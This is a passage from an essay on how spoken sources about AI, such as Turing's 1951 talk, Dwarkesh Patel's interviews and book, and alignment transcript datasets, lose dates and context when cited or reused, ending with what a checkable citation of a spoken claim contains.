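El Louadi and Ben Romdhane do warn, just before the table, that the spread of dates probably reflects a lack of agreement about definitions. Readers who copy a row into their own work will leave out that warning. They can cite "El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025", which looks like any other citation of a paper, so their own readers won't see that the date came from an interview.

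### From Turing's talk to *The Scaling Era*

Printing a talk in full is the oldest way to make it citable. In a 1951 talk, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", the mathematician Alan Turing said he expected thinking machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" and eventually "take control". Jha and colleagues quote these phrases as one of the first warnings of an AI takeover. They give the year as 1951 but cite "Turing, 2004", presumably a collection of his writings published half a century after he died.

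Historians usually place Turing's talk at the '51 Society, a discussion programme that the BBC produced in Manchester. If they are right, one of the founding texts on AI takeover began as a radio talk for a general audience, much as Yudkowsky's best-known statement of his case was a podcast. No recording of Turing's voice is known to survive, so scholars can't check whether he kept to the text.

Patel and Gavin Leech, the podcast's former head of research, similarly made Patel's own interviews into a book, *The Scaling Era: An Oral History of AI, 2019–2025*, which Stripe Press published in October 2025. The title refers to the discovery that AI models improve predictably as developers give them more data and computing power. According to American Affairs' review, *Between Hype and History*, the book draws on more than a hundred conversations Patel had recorded since 2020. Arena's review,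 *Dwarkesh Patel's Chronicle of Intelligence*, gives the figures as more than a hundred hours of recording and about eighteen speakers.

Patel and Leech cut the interviews into excerpts and arranged them in eight chapters by subject, such as safety, the inputs to AI and the pace of progress. Each chapter has a short explanation followed by about a dozen excerpts. The chapter on scaling quotes Amodei, Kaplan, Sutskever and the researcher Carl Shulman in turn within five pages. The book also has a primer on machine learning at the front, definitions of unfamiliar terms in the margins, and short biographies of the speakers at the back. The excerpts still sound like speech, with sentences that run on, break off and start again.

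This arrangement makes the ideas much easier to follow. Outsiders who would be lost in a two-hour conversation get definitions when they need them and can see what several experts think about one question. But it also removes each answer from its original conversation, where the speaker may have been replying to a challenge or correcting something said ten minutes earlier.

Reusing an interview in another work obscures its date more than any other detail. American Affairs' reviewer quotes Amodei on why scaling works ("we still don't know") and cites page 23 of the book. Amodei probably said this in August 2023, when Patel's first question to him was why scaling works. Someone who follows the footnote will find a book from 2025, and could think the remark describes what was known that year. Arena's reviewer notes that the book covers interviews up to November 2024, nearly a year before it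 went on sale.

A few passages can be cited only from the book, such as those from Patel's interview with Kaplan. According to Arena's review, Kaplan estimates that training an AGI would take 10²⁹ or 10³⁰ calculations and thinks developers will get there by 2030, though he gives a 10 to 30 per cent chance that he is "just kind of nuts". Arena's reviewer compares this with about 10²⁵ for the largest models and concludes that training has to grow by a factor of a hundred thousand, which is correct for Kaplan's higher figure, but the lower one requires a factor of only ten thousand. Readers can correct this arithmetic from the printed numbers, but nobody outside the project could tell if Patel and Leech had misheard one of them.

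### The timelines chapter

The last full chapter is the shortest, at six pages. In it, Patel sets out when his guests expect AGI. Their estimates range from 2025 to 2040, and some guests decline to give one. According to a footnote to the chapter's title, "each interviewee uses a different definition of AGI". Arena's reviewer calls this one of the most revealing sentences in the book.

If the footnote is right, the answers in the chapter aren't directly comparable, though American Affairs' reviewer calls it an "apples-to-apples comparison across all subjects" and finds it "clarifying and satisfying". In Patel's 2023 interviews, for example, Amodei gave a date for a chatbot and Christiano gave one for a Dyson sphere. The answers also date from different times. Patel was already interviewing leading AI researchers a few months after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so two neighbouring dates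 in the chapter could come from interviews more than a year and several generations of models apart.

The reviewer concludes from the chapter only that these people think AGI is years away, not generations. This holds despite the problem with definitions, because almost any definition gives a date before 2040. But it can't be extended to experts in general, because Patel chose these ones. The reviewer also points out that the book has nothing from LeCun, who thinks large language models are a dead end, or from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that scaling will run into fundamental limits. The book's main dissenter is Chollet, the AI researcher whom Yudkowsky had answered in writing. The book can include only people Patel has talked to, so its gaps probably come from his guest list.

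American Affairs' reviewer sees "a community talking to itself" in Patel's book. That fits the evidence better than the Arena reviewer's view that Patel is uniquely placed to give readers "the full spectrum of opinion". The community still disagrees about a lot. Some members think present safety methods are adequate, and others think nobody will be able to control what the companies are building. Patel has since interviewed Karpathy and Richard Sutton, who are more doubtful about scaling, but both interviews came too late for the book.

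The subtitle's description of the book as an "oral history" can also be questioned. American Affairs' review opens by objecting that oral historians have traditionally recorded people whom official archives ignore, such as steelworkers, miners and former slaves, whereas Patel's subjects include the heads of Meta, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. This isn't a strong reason to reject the label, because Kuhn's interviews with the founders of quantum physics were also about a scientific elite, and historians have used them as oral history for decades.

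A better reason for doubt is that Patel mostly asks his guests about the future, while oral historians ask about the past. Kuhn could compare the physicists' memories with letters and papers, but nobody can check a forecast for 2035 yet. Oral historians also usually keep each interview whole so that later scholars can use it for their own questions. *The Scaling Era* is closer to an anthology, with excerpts sorted by subject that are mainly useful for the questions its editors had in mind. For historians, the archive is the podcast itself, where most of the full recordings are still available, and the book is a good guide to it.

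### Interviews as data

Programs now process far more transcripts than people read. In 2022, Kirchner and colleagues made one of the first large collections of alignment writing for programs to use. They gathered 6,062 texts on alignment, along with tens of thousands of others for comparison. Of the alignment texts, 494 (about 8 per cent) are transcripts of lectures and interviews.

Interviews make up a smaller share. Only 12 of the transcripts, all from Gates's project, are labelled as interviews with AI researchers. Another 457 come from two lists of YouTube videos. According to *AI Alignment YouTube Playlists*, a LessWrong post about the lists, 366 of the 582 videos then on them relied heavily on slides, so most were presumably talks. If the transcripts have the same mix, interviews make up no more than 3 or 4 per cent of the alignment texts. Speech makes up a larger share of the words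 than of the texts, though, because transcripts tend to be long. The average text in the whole collection has about 1,300 words, while American Affairs' reviewer puts a full transcript of one of Patel's interviews at 12,000.

Kirchner and colleagues used existing transcripts where they could find them. They ran the other recordings through Otter, a commercial transcription service, and paid contractors to correct the spelling and formatting. Otter accepted only 100 hours per user each month, so the compiler of the playlists had split the audio into batches of about 90 hours and asked readers to lend their accounts. At that scale, anyone was unlikely to compare every sentence with the recording, so errors that change the meaning, such as a missing "not", could remain after the spelling was corrected.

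The notes to the first version of the *AI Alignment Research Dataset* (2022) still asked for volunteers to help clean the transcripts, and mentioned hopes of labelling each video as a lecture or a conversation. A later version has 14,271 texts, with separate fields for the title, authors, web address and publication date, but none for the lecture-or-conversation label, the speaker, the question or the position in the recording. These fields suit a paper, because its authors all agree with it and its date is close to when they wrote it. For an interview, they can't show which of two people said a sentence, and the publication date may be months after the recording.

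The makers of the later version warn anyone training a language model on it that the LessWrong posts contain too much about doom. Their description has no similar warning about machine-made transcripts, though it says parts of the collection still need cleaning.

Kirchner and colleagues left the transcripts out when they mapped the field. They used only papers and Alignment Forum posts to sort it into five areas, from theoretical foundations to AI governance. They thought limiting the sources this way was unlikely to cause much bias, because people tend to repost or announce blog articles and reports on the forum, but they didn't make that argument about interviews. Someone who had explained their views mainly on podcasts would barely appear on the map. Their words would still be in the collection, which the team used to train a language model to summarize long articles.

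In November 2023, Michael Trazzi, who has also interviewed AI researchers, uploaded *talk-to-paul* (mtrazzi, 2023), a dataset for training a language model to talk like Christiano. It combines Christiano's posts and comments on LessWrong with podcast transcripts, including interviews by Wiblin, Bergal, Filan and Patel conducted over about four years.

Trazzi prepared the material in two formats. The first keeps a whole conversation as a single block of text, with each speaker's name before their words. For the second, he cut the interviews into pairs, each containing what the other person had just said and Christiano's reply, with both names removed. A model trained on thousands of such pairs learns to predict Christiano's likely reply.

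Each question-and-answer pair keeps the question, which most papers leave out when they cite an interview, but only the most recent one. In the 2019 interview with Wiblin, Christiano estimated at least a one in three chance that everything turns out well even if researchers never fully understand how to align AI and improvising doesn't work either. He built up those conditions over a long answer. After Wiblin made a short comment about people showing restraint, Christiano said "One-third is my number" and repeated only one of the conditions. A model trained on the second pair alone would get the estimate without the other condition.

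Neither format has a separate place for the date or the show. In the same interview, Christiano says he spends most of his time on AI safety at OpenAI. He had left the company well before Trazzi uploaded the dataset, but a model trained on it would be unable to reliably identify this answer as out of date. The model would also mix his opinions from 2019 with those from 2023.

Copying a transcript can also remove its warnings. Patel's page for the Christiano interview has a notice above the transcript that it was machine-generated, may contain errors, and would be replaced by a human-made version in about a week. Trazzi's copy omits the notice and begins with Patel's first words. This is probably harmless in an experimental chatbot, as long as nobody mistakes its output for a quotation, which would be easy to do with a fluent sentence in Christiano's style that includes a percentage.

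Material also enters these collections through reading lists. The later version of the Kirchner dataset includes the recommended readings of AGI Safety Fundamentals, a well-known introductory course, as a separate source, so the organisers' choices for students also determine part of what goes into the dataset. The ten-episode feed from 80,000 Hours is a similar list for listeners, made up entirely of podcast episodes.

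### What a checkable citation contains

A reader needs six things to check a spoken claim. They would be as follows for the sentence from Amodei that supports Bowkis and colleagues.

| Part of the citation | Amodei on generalisation |
|---|---|
| Speaker | Dario Amodei, with Patel named as the interviewer |
| Show and episode | Dwarkesh Podcast, "We are near the end of the exponential" |
| Recording date | Late January or February 2026 |
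| Timestamp | Between 12:36 and 29:42 |
| Question | Patel's objection that stressing verifiable tasks implies models don't generalise |
| Transcript | The show's own page, as a saved copy with the date of saving |

The page doesn't give the recording date, so it has to be inferred. Amodei mentions how much revenue Anthropic added in January, so the conversation can't have taken place much before the end of that month, and Patel published it in February. Remarks about dates in conversation are less reliable. Patel begins by saying he and Amodei last talked three years ago, but it had been two and a half.

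The timestamp is a range because the transcript gives start times for chapters, not individual answers. Anyone with the recording could narrow it to the second, as Wikipedia's editors did for Destiny. This takes the author a few seconds and saves readers who check the claim from searching the whole conversation.

Authors leave out the question more often than any other part, but it can usually fit into the sentence that reports the answer. "Asked about a Dyson sphere, Christiano said 40 per cent by 2040" is barely longer than the same sentence without the question. When the host suggested a number and the guest merely agreed with it, the citation should make that clear.

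A good transcript stays at a fixed web address. AXRP's 2021 transcript of Filan's interview with Christiano is on the show's own site, at an address that includes the publication date, and Filan tells listeners at the start where to find it. But the text on a show's own page can still change. Patel promised to replace one of his transcripts, and Branwen still adds paragraphs to his own. A copy saved in a public web archive shows the text as it was when the author quoted it.

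Many authors instead give the date they consulted a page. This is less useful, since readers learn from it only that the text may have changed since then, and it is easy to get wrong. Bowkis and colleagues give 5 June 2026 for the Amodei interview, but their paper, with that date in it, was already online on 14 May. They may have meant 6 May and swapped the day and month.
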